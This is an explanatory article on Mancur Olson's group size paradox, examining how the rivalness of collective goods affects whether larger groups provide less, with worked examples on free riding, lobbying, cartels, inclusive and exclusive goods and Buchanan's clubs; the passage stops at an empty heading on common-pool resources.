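# Rivalness of collective goods and whether larger groups provide less

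## Olson's claim that larger groups provide less

In the theory of collective action, the group size paradox is the claim that a large group has more difficulty than a small one in providing itself with something all its members want. The American economist Mancur Olson proposed it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in opposition to a view he found across the social sciences of his day. Theorists of labour unions, Marxists writing on class and political scientists studying pressure groups all assumed that people with a common interest will act to further it, much as one person acts to further his own. Olson accepted their premise that people mostly look after themselves where money is at stake, but denied that people with a common interest will therefore act to further it.

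In an industry of many small producers, all might gain from a tariff on imports, but someone has to pay for the lobbying. If the campaign succeeds, the price rises for every producer, including those who did not contribute, and one small producer's contribution would barely change the odds of success. A producer who cares only about his own profit will therefore not contribute, even if he is sure that the tariff would benefit him. Olson tested this reasoning on the state. A state can appeal to patriotism, and often to a shared language or creed, and it supplies law and order, which nobody can do without. Yet he observed that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, and all of them tax.

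The idea that larger groups provide less is older than Olson's 1965 account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds it in David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he backs out, but that a thousand people could hardly manage it. He gave two reasons: so many people find it hard to work out a joint plan, and each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. Olson knew the passage; the philosopher John Rawls had reminded him of it. Olson added a general argument in the terms of economics, then applied it to unions, farm lobbies and professional associations.

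Much of the interest in the claim comes from politics. According to *Group size paradox* (Pecorino, 2025), Olson concluded that concentrated interests are likely to win out over diffuse ones because they are better able to supply themselves with political action, which is a public good for the interest group's members though not for society at large. By this reasoning, a few large producers will organise to keep a tariff, but the millions of consumers who would gain from its repeal will not organise against it. In 1974, however, John Chamberlin and Martin McGuire showed in separate papers that a larger group provides more of some goods in total. Whether it does depends on how rival the good is, which Olson's definition of a collective good leaves open.

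### Collective goods, rival and nonrival

Olson called a good collective if, whenever one member of a group consumes it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the other members. Economists call such a good nonexcludable, because nobody can feasibly keep people who did not pay from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting from it. Exclusion counts as infeasible even when it is physically possible, if it is too costly to be worthwhile. A good is collective only with respect to some group. Olson's example was a parade, which is a collective good for the people whose windows overlook the route and a private one for those who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands.

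A good is rival to the extent that one person's use of it leaves less for others, and nonrival if it leaves them just as much. A grain of rice is rival because Bob and Sally cannot both eat it. Bruckner's Ninth Symphony is nonrival because Sally can enjoy it without taking anything from Bob.

Older writers, including Olson, described nonrivalness in terms of cost and called it jointness of supply, meaning that serving another user costs little or nothing extra. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, give a bridge as the classic case, because it costs the same however many people cross it. They also point out that jointness comes in degrees, ranging from goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number who enjoy them to goods whose whole cost is fixed, with most real goods somewhere between.

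A pure public good is both nonexcludable and fully nonrival. National defence is the textbook example. An army that protects Sally from invasion cannot easily leave Bob out, and protecting him does not make her less safe. All four combinations of the two properties occur, so neither property determines the other.

| | Rival | Nonrival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | a grain of rice | a film in a cinema |
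| Nonexcludable | fish in the open sea | national defence |

Fish in the open sea are rival but largely nonexcludable. It is hard to keep other boats away, and the others cannot catch a fish that one crew has landed. A film in a cinema is excludable but mostly nonrival. The cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, and one more viewer does not stop the others from watching the whole film, although a tall viewer may block someone's view. Technology and law can also change how a good is classified. Radio broadcasts were nonexcludable until digital transmission made it possible to exclude listeners.

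Olson defined collective goods only by nonexcludability. In a footnote, he acknowledged that at least one type he meant to discuss had no jointness, and that few if any had enough to count as pure public goods. Most, he added, still had a large measure of it. He later separated "inclusive" from "exclusive" collective goods on roughly this basis, but he stated his conclusion about group size for collective goods in general, whatever their degree of jointness.

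Rivalness also affects what one ought to measure. Total provision is the sum of what all members contribute to a good, while service per member is what each of them gets from it after crowding. The two are equal for a fully nonrival good but can differ greatly for a rival one. If a village's population doubles, an hour of fireworks is still an hour for every villager, but each villager finds a free seat less often on the park's ten benches.

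### Three claims in one sentence

Olson summed up his discussion of small groups in the words "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." The word "less" can bear at least three meanings:

- A large group may provide none of the good at all.
- Total provision is smaller in a larger group than in a smaller one.
- The shortfall is greater in a larger group, meaning that total provision lies further below the amount that would be best for the group as a whole.

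In the sentence just before his summary, Olson made the claim about the shortfall and a version of the claim about providing nothing, writing that a larger group is less likely to act to obtain even a minimal amount. He did not say there that total provision falls, but his summary can naturally be read that way, and later economists have counted a falling total among his propositions. They sometimes call this claim and the claim that large groups may provide nothing, taken together, the strong version of the paradox, and the claim about the shortfall the weak version.

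These claims need to be kept apart because one can be true where another is false. The best amount of a nonrival good for a group is reached when a further unit costs as much as it is worth to all the members combined. A member who thinks only of himself stops sooner, when a further unit costs him as much as it is worth to him alone. Each newcomer adds his own benefit to the combined value and so raises the best amount, whether or not anybody gives more. Suppose that a group of ten provides 20 units of a good when 40 would be best, and that after growing to a hundred members it provides 25 when 400 would be best. Total provision has risen by 5 units, but the shortfall has risen from 20 units to 375. Two people who agree on these facts could therefore disagree about whether the larger group does better, if one looks only at the total and the other only at the shortfall.

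### Free riding in a group of five

All three claims rest on free riding, which means enjoying a good that others pay for without contributing oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a member is tempted to free ride when his benefit depends mainly on what others give, his own contribution would probably cost him more than it returns, and his decision has little effect on theirs. A small game makes these conditions precise.

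Five people with the same tastes and the same means can each contribute one unit of a pure public good, or nothing. A unit costs its giver 8 and brings each of the five, the giver included, a benefit of 5. What one member ends up with depends on his own choice and on how many of the other four give:

| Others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He does not give | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
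| He gives | −3 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |

In every column he is better off by 3 if he keeps his money, because giving costs him 8 and returns 5. The other four face the same table, so nobody gives and everybody ends with 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by changing his own contribution while the others keep theirs. Anyone who started giving alone would drop from 0 to −3. If all five gave, each would receive 25, pay 8 and keep 17, for a group total of 85. But self-interested players would not keep giving, since any one of them could raise his 17 to 20 by stopping. Game theorists call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma.

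Strictly speaking, no one in the equilibrium free rides, because there is no good to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes two forms of the problem. In one, the incentive to hold back prevents the good from being produced at all, while in the other, some members produce too little of it and the rest enjoy it without contributing.

If the group has *n* members and the other numbers stay the same, a unit still costs its giver 8 and returns 5 to him, so nobody gives, whatever *n* is. If everybody gave, each member would receive 5*n* and pay 8. The group therefore loses *n*(5*n* − 8) by not giving.

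| Members | Total provision | Best amount | Loss per member | Loss to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 85 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 420 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 492 | 49,200 |

The shortfall in units grows in proportion to group size. The resulting loss grows much faster, because a larger group forgoes more units and each of those units would have served more people. The game therefore supports the claim about the shortfall. It doesn't support the claim that total provision falls with size, because the total is already zero and cannot fall. It is also weaker evidence than it appears to be for the claim that large groups may provide nothing, since two people in the same game provide nothing either. They provide nothing because a unit returns less to its giver than he gives up to provide it.

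### Privileged groups

That obstacle disappears if at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for some of it alone. Olson called such a group privileged. In the game of five, if one member got 10 from each unit instead of 5, she would spend 8 to get 10, whatever the others did. The others would still lose 3 by giving, so they would hold back and collect 5 each from her unit. The group would get one unit instead of none and be better off by 22 (benefits of 30, less the cost of 8). That is still well short of the 110 it would gain if all five gave.

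The example shows two features that Olson expected in small groups. They provide too little of the good even when they provide some, and the burden falls on the member who cares most, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He allowed that a privileged group might provide none of the good for a time, if every member who could afford it waited for another to buy it, but he did not expect people to keep making that mistake forever.

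A small group is not necessarily privileged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Splitting the cost would leave each of them 25 better off. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100, so if both act on self-interest, neither pays and the station isn't built. If Bob had valued the station at 160, he would have built it himself and Sally would have listened for free.

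Olson distinguished two further kinds of group. In an intermediate group, no member would pay for the good alone, but there are few enough members to notice whether any one of them contributes, and they may or may not arrange to provide it. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. He argued that a latent group provides none of the good unless someone adds a "selective incentive", a penalty or reward that each member receives according to whether they contribute. Examples are punishment for not paying taxes and cheap insurance for trade union members.

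A group's type depends on more than its size. Olson noted that a group is more likely to provide itself with a good if its members have very unequal interests in it, or if the good is worth a lot compared with its cost. He still expected large groups to be latent as a rule, because he believed each member's share of the group's gain shrinks as the group grows.

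## The assumption about shares in Olson's argument

That belief rests on a few lines of algebra in the first chapter of Olson's book. The algebra describes a single member deciding how much of a collective good to buy at his own expense. Drawing a conclusion about large groups from it requires specifying what else changes when a new member joins, which Olson largely didn't do.

### How much one member buys

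Olson's illustration is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Let *T* be the level of the good, here the rate of the rebate. Let *S* be the size of the group's stake, meaning what one more unit of *T* is worth to all the members together; for the owners it depends on the total assessed value of their property. The group then gains *S* × *T*. If one member gets a fraction *F* of that gain and pays the whole cost *C* himself, he comes out ahead by

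*F* × *S* × *T* − *C*.

The cost of a collective good depends on how much of it is provided. Olson expected the first unit to be expensive, because many collective goods can't be provided in small amounts and because the group may have to set up an organisation first. He expected further units to become expensive again once the group's demands began to look excessive.

A member who buys any of the good keeps buying until the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit, equals his gain from that unit, *F* × *S*. The best level for the group is where the marginal cost equals *S*. Whether a member buys any at all depends on whether his total gain, *F* × *S* × *T*, exceeds the total cost at the level he would choose. Olson added that once the member with the largest *F* has as much as he wants, nobody else has a reason to buy more.

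He then extended the argument from one member to group size in a single sentence, claiming that the more members a group has, "other things equal", the smaller each member's *F*, and so the more serious the shortfall.

### What "other things equal" leaves out

In a group of *n* equal members, *F* is 1/*n*, so it falls as people join. But a member's decision depends on *F* × *S*, and *S* may change too.

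Suppose ten owners have identical houses, and the rebate is measured in steps that each save every owner $10. Reaching level *T* costs *T*² dollars in lobbying, so the marginal cost is 2*T*. Then *S* is $100 and *F* is 1/10, so *F* × *S* is $10. An owner acting alone buys 5 steps, paying $25 and saving $50. The best level for the ten together is 50 steps.

Now suppose the group grows to a hundred owners. If the city grants the rebate as a rate that applies to every house, each new house adds to the total rebate, so *S* rises to $1,000 while *F* falls to 1/100, and *F* × *S* is still $10. If the city instead pays the rebate out of a fund, and each step adds $100 to the fund regardless of how many owners share it, *S* stays at $100 and *F* × *S* falls to $1.

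| | Members | *F* | *S* | *F* × *S* | Steps one member buys | Best level | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for every house | 10 | 1/10 | $100 | $10 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Rate for every house | 100 | 1/100 | $1,000 | $10 | 5 | 500 | 495 |
| Fixed fund | 10 | 1/10 | $100 | $10 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Fixed fund | 100 | 1/100 | $100 | $1 | 0.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

The rebate at a set rate is nonrival, since one owner's saving takes nothing from another's. For such a good, *F* × *S* is simply what a further unit is worth to the member himself, and strangers who also benefit do not alter it. The fund is rival, and there the product shrinks as 1/*n*. The shortfall grows in both cases, so Olson's claim about the shortfall does not depend on which kind of good he had in mind. The level that a member is willing to buy falls only when the members divide a fixed sum. (The example leaves out effects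 on members' real incomes, which Chamberlin and McGuire took into account.)

The same difference determines whether the larger group gets anything at all. If filing the petition also requires a $15 fee, an owner in the group of ten still comes out $10 ahead by paying for everything himself, and so does an owner in the group of a hundred if the rate applies to every house. But an owner who gets a hundredth of a fixed fund would have to pay $15.25 to save 50 cents, so nobody in that group acts.

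"Other things equal" can mean two things. It could mean that the group's total stake stays the same, in which case a newcomer reduces every existing member's stake. If instead each member's own stake stays the same, *F* still falls, but nobody's incentive does. It is hard to be sure which Olson meant. In a footnote on the same page, he assumed for convenience that every member receives the same amount of the good, and remarked that this is always so for a pure public good. But every newcomer who values a pure public good adds to *S*. Olson also noted there that the shortfall and the uneven burden remain if members crowd one another a little. That is true, but neither is a fall in the level of provision.

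The fixed sum fits the application Olson worked out right after the formula, an industry whose firms could raise their price by producing less. Buyers will take only so much at a given price, so a new firm's sales come out of the other firms' sales. Suppose that production costs nothing and that a 1% cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4%. If a firm with a quarter of the market cuts its own output by 1%, the industry's output falls by 0.25% and the price rises by 1%, so the firm roughly breaks even. If one of a thousand equal firms makes the same cut, the price rises by only 0.004% and the firm loses nearly 1% of its revenue. The fixed sum also fits Olson's partnerships and companies. Each of a thousand stockholders has less reason to challenge a bad manager than each of ten would, because each gets a smaller share of the same profits. But a lobby for lower taxes or a tariff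 has no fixed sum to divide unless the legislature caps the total, and lobbies are among the groups Olson's argument is best known for.

### Terminals, a compiler and a network fee

Oliver and Marwell made the contrast concrete with examples from university computing. For a rival good, they imagined a department whose rules require that every computer terminal stand in a public room, open to all members. Half the members want to work at any one time, so a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A terminal costs $500, and a researcher can buy one out of her grant. By their reckoning it improves her own access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. She will therefore buy it only if full access is worth more than $5,000 to her in the first, or $50,000 in the second. (By their own count of terminals the fractions should be a fifth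 and a fiftieth, which would halve both sums and leave the tenfold difference as it is.)

Their nonrival good was a compiler they had to buy for their own simulations. The licence covered the whole computer. They could have kept the compiler in a private file, but other people's use of it took nothing from them, so they put it where everybody could use it. The number of other potential users did not affect whether it was worth buying.

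Oliver and Marwell thought that few collective goods resemble the terminals. Most goods without jointness are easy to withhold from those who do not pay, and they had to invent the rule about the public room to get one that was not. Fish in the open sea, however, are a real exception. Their view is more convincing for political campaigns, if the cost counted is what the campaigners spend on lobbying. A tax break for a thousand companies costs taxpayers more than a tax break for one, but the lobbying may cost the same. It may also cost more, if officials fight harder to keep a larger sum, and in that case a larger group is at a disadvantage.

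If a larger group leaves each member's incentive alone, it can still improve the odds that somebody pays, because it is more likely to include a person with unusual interest and unusual means. Oliver and Marwell worked this out for the fee to connect a computer centre to BITNET, an early international network. One user has to pay the whole fee out of his own research funds. Let *p* be the chance that any given user is both willing and able to do so. All *n* users fail to pay with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one pays is

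1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.01, this is about 10% for a centre with 10 users, about 60% for one with 100, and nearly 100% for one with 1,000.

The argument depends on *p* staying the same as the group grows, which is reasonable for a network link if one user's messages don't noticeably slow another's. For a rival good, *p* would fall because each buyer gets less for his money. If it fell exactly in proportion to group size, from 0.01 with 10 users to 0.001 with 100, the chance that somebody pays would remain close to 10%, because the larger number of potential buyers would offset the weaker incentive. Larger groups are less likely to include someone who pays only if *p* falls faster than that. It might well do so for the terminals, where a buyer would have to value access at $50,000 instead of $5,000.

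The calculation also assumes that everyone willing to pay for the good does so. A centre with 1,000 users can expect ten such people, and each may wait for one of the other nine to pay. Oliver and Marwell did not think that this stops people when the cost is low. When the power fails, many of those affected leave it to someone else to telephone the company, but someone nearly always calls, and a larger outage usually brings more calls even if a smaller proportion of people make them. If a good is so expensive that no member would or could pay for it alone, *p* is zero and unaided individuals provide nothing, whatever the size of the group. They concluded that the obstacle to collective action is the high cost of the good, not the number of people who share it.

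### Hardin's subgroup

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups do worse. In a larger group, a single member gets a smaller fraction of the gain, any small subset of members also gets a smaller fraction, and organising costs more. The second reason is his reply to the point that a few members may find it worthwhile to pool their money for a good that nobody would buy alone. The first two reasons rest on the same assumption about shares.

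The political scientist Russell Hardin discussed subsets of groups in *Collective Action* (1982). He summarized Olson's central conclusion as "large groups will fail; small groups may succeed", a line Oliver and Marwell quote, and did not think that it followed. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, he objected that Olson had confused two ways of sorting groups, one by their number of members and the other by whether they are privileged or latent. The second depends not on the total membership *n* but on *k*, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain from providing the good even if nobody else helped. A group is privileged if *k* is 1 and latent if *k* is larger, with intermediate groups just above 1.

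In the previous section's game of five, a unit cost 8 and brought every member 5. One person who pays alone loses 3, but two who split the cost get 10 between them, so *k* is 2, and it stays 2 however large the group is. Suppose instead that each unit yields a fixed 25 for the members to divide. With five members, each still gets 5 and *k* is again 2. With a hundred members, each gets 0.25, and it takes 33 of them to gain by splitting the cost. So when the good is rival, increasing the group's size does turn it from nearly privileged to latent, much as Olson expected.

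A small *k* does not guarantee that anyone acts. The subgroup's members face a free rider problem of their own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and they may also resent everyone else for benefiting without contributing. In an exchange between two people, one can refuse to deal with a cheat, but the subgroup cannot punish outsiders by withholding the good without harming itself.

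### Contributions too small to notice

Olson also had an argument that does not depend on shares of the benefit. In a fairly small organisation, a member who stops paying noticeably raises the bill for the others. They may then stop too, and the fear of this may keep him paying. If ten members split a cost of $1,000 and one drops out, each of the remaining nine pays about $111 instead of $100. If a hundred members split it and one drops out, each remaining member's bill rises from $10 to about $10.10, and hardly anyone will care.

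This argument applies to nonrival goods as well as rival ones, and it gives good reason to expect mutual pressure to weaken as a group grows. A group can offset some of this weakening by publishing who has paid. Olson allowed for this, though he knew of no group that had done much more than improve information. But the argument doesn't apply to members who would buy the good for their own use, as the researchers who bought the compiler did, because they would buy it whether or not anyone noticed.

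The difficulty is that Olson turned this observation into his definition of latent groups, and he used "large" and "latent" as near synonyms. If a large group is by definition one in which nobody has a reason to contribute, then large groups necessarily do not provide for themselves, but we learn nothing about groups with many members. A million people whose good is paid for by one rich member would count as a small group rather than a counterexample. This is why Oliver and Marwell call the argument "either tautological or wrong". It is tautological on this definition, and wrong as a general claim if "large" means numerous and the good is nonrival.

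Olson anticipated this problem in a long footnote. He imagined a very small group that wants a good so cheap that any one member would gladly pay for it. Millions of people then join, and the cost stays the same. The original buyer still has his reason to buy, so the large group gets a little of the good. Olson admitted that he could rule out such cases by calling every group that provides for itself "small", but he refused because this would make that part of his theory impossible to refute. He relied instead on the empirical hypothesis, which he called "surely reasonable", that the goods large groups want cost more than the small fraction of the total benefit that any one member would get.

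That answers the charge of circularity, but a good whose cost stays the same while millions join is what economists mean by a nonrival good, so the exception Olson dismissed as empirically trivial covers a whole class of goods. Nor is a small fraction of the benefit necessarily a small amount, since a millionth of a billion dollars is still $1,000. The hypothesis requires that no member values the good at more than it costs, which is a claim about prices and tastes. This is surely true of national defence, but it is just as true of ten people who would like an army, so it gives no reason to think that ten would succeed where ten million fail. A fair comparison of group sizes holds the good and its cost fixed, and then the larger group has, if anything, the better chance of including someone who will pay.

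Olson also wrote of his exception that, even if the large group did get some of the good, one could hardly say it was acting in its own interest, because it would have only a tiny fraction of the best amount. He was right, as the table of rebates shows (5 steps where 500 would be best). But by then he was defending the claim about the shortfall instead of the claim that large groups provide nothing.

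### The cost of organising

Olson's third reason, the cost of organising, does not depend on rivalness. When no member will pay for the good alone, members have to find one another, bargain over who pays what, and perhaps hire staff. A group cannot buy a tiny amount of organisation, so it has to meet some minimum cost before it gets any of the good. Olson argued that this minimum rises with the number of members, though he granted that the cost per member need not rise. A privileged group can do without organising, and a group that already exists for some other purpose has already met much of the cost.

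Oliver and Marwell replied that the expense of organising depends on how many people contribute, not on how many benefit. They added that a larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose the users of a computer centre want a software package that costs $125 and are willing to give about $5 each on average. If everyone is willing to give exactly $5, it takes 25 people, whatever the size of the centre. If some would give much more than others, a larger centre will contain more of these generous users. When willingness to give is moderately skewed, the smallest number of people who could cover the price is 15 in a centre with 100 users, 9 with 1,000 and 7 with 10,000.

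These figures leave out the work of finding the contributors, which was part of what Olson had in mind. He acknowledged that a subset might be enough, but he expected it to be harder to find in a larger group and thought its members would keep bargaining with everyone else to spread the burden. It may well take longer to find the right 7 people among 10,000 than the right 15 among 100. Oliver and Marwell conceded that if a city's social ties were random, the five people willing to give a million dollars each to a geology museum would probably never meet. They replied that ties are not random, since very rich people tend to know one another and the residents whom a new expressway would harm most live next to one another along its route.

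## Olson's inclusive and exclusive collective goods

Olson recognized that collective goods differ in whether one member's use leaves less for the rest. Right after his sentence about larger groups and their common interests, he began a section on how groups regard newcomers. A firm wants its competitors to leave the industry and would ideally have the market to itself, but a lobby almost always wants more members, and some associations try to make membership compulsory. This difference puzzled him because he had just argued that a firm restricting its output and a member paying for a lobby are in the same position, since most of the benefit of their actions goes to others.

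Olson argued that the benefit of a high price is fixed in amount, since one firm's sales come out of another's. He called this an exclusive collective good. He called a tax cut an inclusive collective good, since any number of firms can join the campaign for it without necessarily reducing what the others get. In a footnote he restated the distinction in terms taken from the economist John Head. Both goods are nonexcludable within the group, but an exclusive good has no jointness of supply, while an inclusive one has a considerable degree of it. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, treats the two simply as rival and nonrival goods. His example of an exclusive good is a pie that a group cannot keep any of its members from sharing.

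An exclusive collective good is one whose users would like to keep others out but can't. The name is easy to misread as meaning that people can be excluded from the good.

Olson insisted that whether a group is inclusive or exclusive depends on its objective, not on who its members are. Firms in the same industry are an exclusive group when they try to raise their price by producing less, but an inclusive group when they ask the government for lower taxes or a tariff, because they then enlist all the support they can get.

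### When a firm will hold back output

The example of a firm with a quarter of the market, which breaks even when it cuts its output, comes from a general rule. Let *F* be a firm's share of the industry's sales, and let *E* be the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the firm cuts its own output by 1%, the industry's output falls by *F* per cent and the price rises by *F*/*E* per cent. When production costs nothing, the firm gains only if the price rises by more than 1%. So a firm has a reason to restrict output only if

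*F* ≥ *E*,

with equality as the point where it just breaks even. One of a thousand equal firms would need an elasticity of 1/1000 or less. A cut of a thousandth of one per cent in the industry's output would have to raise the price by a full 1%, and hardly any product is like that. Yet the industry as a whole has a share of 1, so all its firms together would gain from cutting back whenever the elasticity is below 1.

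Suppose that the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units sold, and that production is free. A single seller would do best to sell 50 units at $50. If several equal firms each choose their own output, they reach the following Nash equilibria:

| Firms | Units sold | Price | Profit per firm | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 4 | 80 | $20 | $400 | $1,600 |
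| 9 | 90 | $10 | $100 | $900 |
| 99 | 99 | $1 | $1 | $99 |

In every row the elasticity of demand equals one firm's share of sales, as the rule requires. Olson pointed out that his market analysis matched the one the French economist Augustin Cournot gave in the nineteenth century.

Firms contribute to the high price by holding back some of the 100 units they could give away. Their total contribution falls from 50 units with one firm to 20 with four and 1 with ninety-nine, although 50 would be best for the industry in every row. A larger group therefore provides less of this good in total and falls further short of the best amount. The profit column also shows why no firm wants another to enter.

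### Holdouts

Firms might try to avoid this result by agreeing to limit output. If the four firms in the table each limit themselves to 12.5 units, the price rises to $50 and each earns $625 instead of $400. But if one firm stays out and the other three insist on a price of $50, they have to withdraw a unit for every extra unit the outsider sells, until the outsider supplies all 50 and earns the whole $2,500. Olson described this extreme case and granted that the three would be foolish to let it go so far.

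Three of the four firms lose by colluding without the fourth, even if they choose their joint output sensibly. Acting as a single seller, they compete with the outsider much as two firms would. Each side sells about 33 units at about $33 and earns $1,111. The three colluding firms get only $370 each, less than they earned without an agreement, so the agreement is worth making only if all four join. Olson thought that an exclusive group almost always needs every firm in the industry to take part. In this example, "nearly every" would be more accurate for larger groups. Of nine firms, eight can profit from colluding without the ninth ($139 each, against $100 before), but seven cannot profit without the other two ($89 each).

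A lone outsider also does less damage if it cannot expand cheaply. Olson allowed for this in a footnote on firms whose costs rise steeply with output. Suppose the outsider's plant can make no more than 15 units. The other three then do best by selling 42.5 units in total at $42.50 each. Their agreement survives because each earns about $602, compared with $452 if all four acted separately. But the outsider earns about $638, so each of the three would rather have been the outsider.

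Any firm can block an agreement that needs every firm's consent, and Olson compared this to a constitution that requires unanimous votes. The four firms gain $900 between them by colluding. The last firm to sign could demand nearly all of it, and the other three would still be slightly better off for giving in. Since each firm can try this, the talks may well collapse even though all four would gain from almost any settlement. Each firm also has to watch the others for signs of a price war meant to drive it out of business. Olson expected a great deal of hard bargaining in such a group because each firm wants its rivals gone but needs the cooperation of those that remain.

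### Members a lobby can do without

A lobby for a tax cut is less vulnerable to firms that refuse to join. Suppose the cut is worth $50,000 to each of ten firms and the campaign costs $100,000. If all ten contribute equally, each pays $10,000 and gains a net $40,000. If four refuse, the other six each pay about $16,700 and still gain about $33,300. Even three firms could afford the campaign and profit from it. No single firm can block the campaign, so none can demand better terms for joining. Olson made an exception for goods that are only just worth their cost. If the campaign cost $480,000, ten contributors would gain $2,000 each but nine would lose money, so any of the ten could hold out for better terms.

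From this Olson concluded that inclusive groups bargain less and are therefore more likely to act. The second conclusion follows less easily than the first. A firm the campaign doesn't need has no bargaining power, but it also has more reason to stay out, since it saves $10,000 and gets the tax cut anyway. A firm whose refusal would stop the campaign has a reason to join, because otherwise it gets no tax cut. Olson recognised this difficulty when he answered a friendly critic, who had suggested that a large organisation might poll its members and provide the good only if nearly all of them pledged to contribute. He replied that a member has no reason to pledge unless his own pledge decides whether the good is provided, in which case he can demand a bribe. A group that avoids the holdout problem may therefore still fail because its members free ride.

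Members of an inclusive group bargain less, but they still have to take one another into account. Hovi gives the example of neighbours who have to clear snow from a shared road. Any of them would do it alone if nobody else did, but each prefers that somebody else do it. There are as many equilibria as neighbours, each with one person shovelling and the rest at home, and nothing in the situation determines which one they will reach. The neighbours aren't rivals over the cleared road, but clearing it may still be delayed while they wait for one another to start.

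Olson also used the distinction to answer the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that political coalitions tend to be just large enough to win. Olson thought this was sound where one side's gain is the other's loss. The argument does not hold for an inclusive group, whose total benefit grows as people join, and Olson thought Riker was wrong to apply it to military alliances.

### Two meanings of "the group"

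Whether an exclusive group wants more members depends on who counts as a member. Olson usually meant all the firms in the industry, which would each prefer to have fewer competitors. In the example, a fifth firm would reduce each firm's profit under a complete agreement from $625 to $500. But "the group" could also mean only the firms that have agreed to restrict output, and they want other firms in the industry to join them as much as a lobby wants new members. If the industry stays at four firms and three are colluding, the fourth firm's joining would raise the profit of each of the three from $370 to $625.

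The same ambiguity affects Olson's initial contrast. Firms in a market dread a new competitor because it will share the benefit, while a lobby welcomes a new member that usually would have benefited anyway and now offers to help pay. To isolate the effect of rivalness, one should compare how an additional beneficiary who contributes nothing affects each group. Such a newcomer harms firms that are holding up a price but makes no difference to firms seeking a lower tax rate, provided the government doesn't limit the total relief. Members of an inclusive group therefore welcome newcomers because they may contribute, and the nonrival good only ensures that members lose nothing by letting them in.

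A tariff is a less clear case on this test than Olson supposed. The duty protects ten domestic producers as well as nine, but the tenth also competes with the others for the customers that the tariff diverts from foreign sellers. The nine will welcome its contribution to the campaign for the tariff, but they might prefer that it had never entered the market.

### Exclusive clubs, unions and slight crowding

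Olson classed the prestige of a fashionable social club as an exclusive collective good, like a high market price, rather than an inclusive one, like a tax cut, even though a club is not a firm. Members value the club because few people belong. If the top "400" of society became the top "4000", he wrote, the gains of the new members would be offset by the losses of the old ones, whose connection would then be only respectable. The example supports his view that the type of good matters more than whether the group operates in a market.

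Labour unions pursue both kinds of good, and Olson thought this explained why their attitude to newcomers seems inconsistent. A union may preach working-class solidarity and demand that employers hire only union members, while its apprenticeship rules keep other workers out of the trade. High-wage jobs are limited, so each new entrant competes for them. Political influence is not limited in this way, so a union seeking it wants as many members as it can find, including workers from other industries. Olson suggested this as one possible reason the United Mine Workers pushed wages to a level that, by the union's own admission, would reduce the number of mining jobs. High wages gave the union's leaders prestige among workers elsewhere, whom the union could recruit.

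Goods that are only slightly crowded are harder to classify. Olson did not require an inclusive good to be fully nonrival. He thought additional users would often, after some point, slightly reduce what the others get. In that case, he wrote, members will welcome only newcomers whose dues at least make up for the crowding they cause.

Suppose fifty households share a beach that is worth $75 a year to each, and every additional household lowers its value to each of the others by 50 cents. A fifty-first household would cost the fifty $25 in all and gain $74.50 itself, so any dues between those two sums would leave everybody better off. Olson expected this to remain true as long as the good had any significant jointness. But the total harm a newcomer does grows with the number of households already there. Once a hundred households use the same beach, one more would cost them $50 in all and gain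 only $49.50, so no dues could satisfy both sides and the group would have reason to refuse newcomers it used to welcome.

Charging dues also requires that the group be able to turn away people who don't pay. This is consistent with Olson's definition, which covers only people within the group. A homeowners' association may be unable to stop a member from enjoying the beach but still able to decide who becomes a member. But if the beach is open to all, the association cannot charge strangers for crowding it, and even the fifty-first household is unwelcome. Whether users want more people to join them therefore depends on whether they can charge the newcomers, as well as on how rival the good is.

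### Buchanan's clubs

Control over admission separates Olson's exclusive groups from the clubs that the economist James Buchanan analysed in 1965. Buchanan was interested in goods that fall between purely private and purely public. His example, according to a guide to his work (Essential Scholars, 2023), was a swimming pool. Many people can share one, but it becomes congested if too many join, which is one reason most clubs limit their membership.

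The size of a club is a compromise between cost and crowding. Suppose that a pool costs $4,000 a year and is worth $1,000 to each family, less $10 for every family that belongs, including itself. No family would build it alone. With 10 families, each gets $900 worth of swimming for $400 and is $500 better off. With 20, each gets $800 worth for $200 and is $600 better off. With 40, crowding reduces the value to $600 and the cost is $100, so each is again $500 better off. The members do best with 20 families, and they can stop at that number because they can lock the gate.

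McNutt (1998), in *Public Goods & Club Goods*, describes a club good as a public good from which people can be excluded, and says that Buchanan and Olson arrived at the question of membership limits independently. Olson likewise noted, in a footnote on Buchanan's paper, then a mimeographed draft, that both of them had asked how existing users fare when more people share a good, but that Buchanan assumed exclusion to be possible. A pool club with too many members can stop admitting people, whereas firms in an overcrowded industry usually cannot keep new competitors out, though they would like to.

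### Common-pool resources

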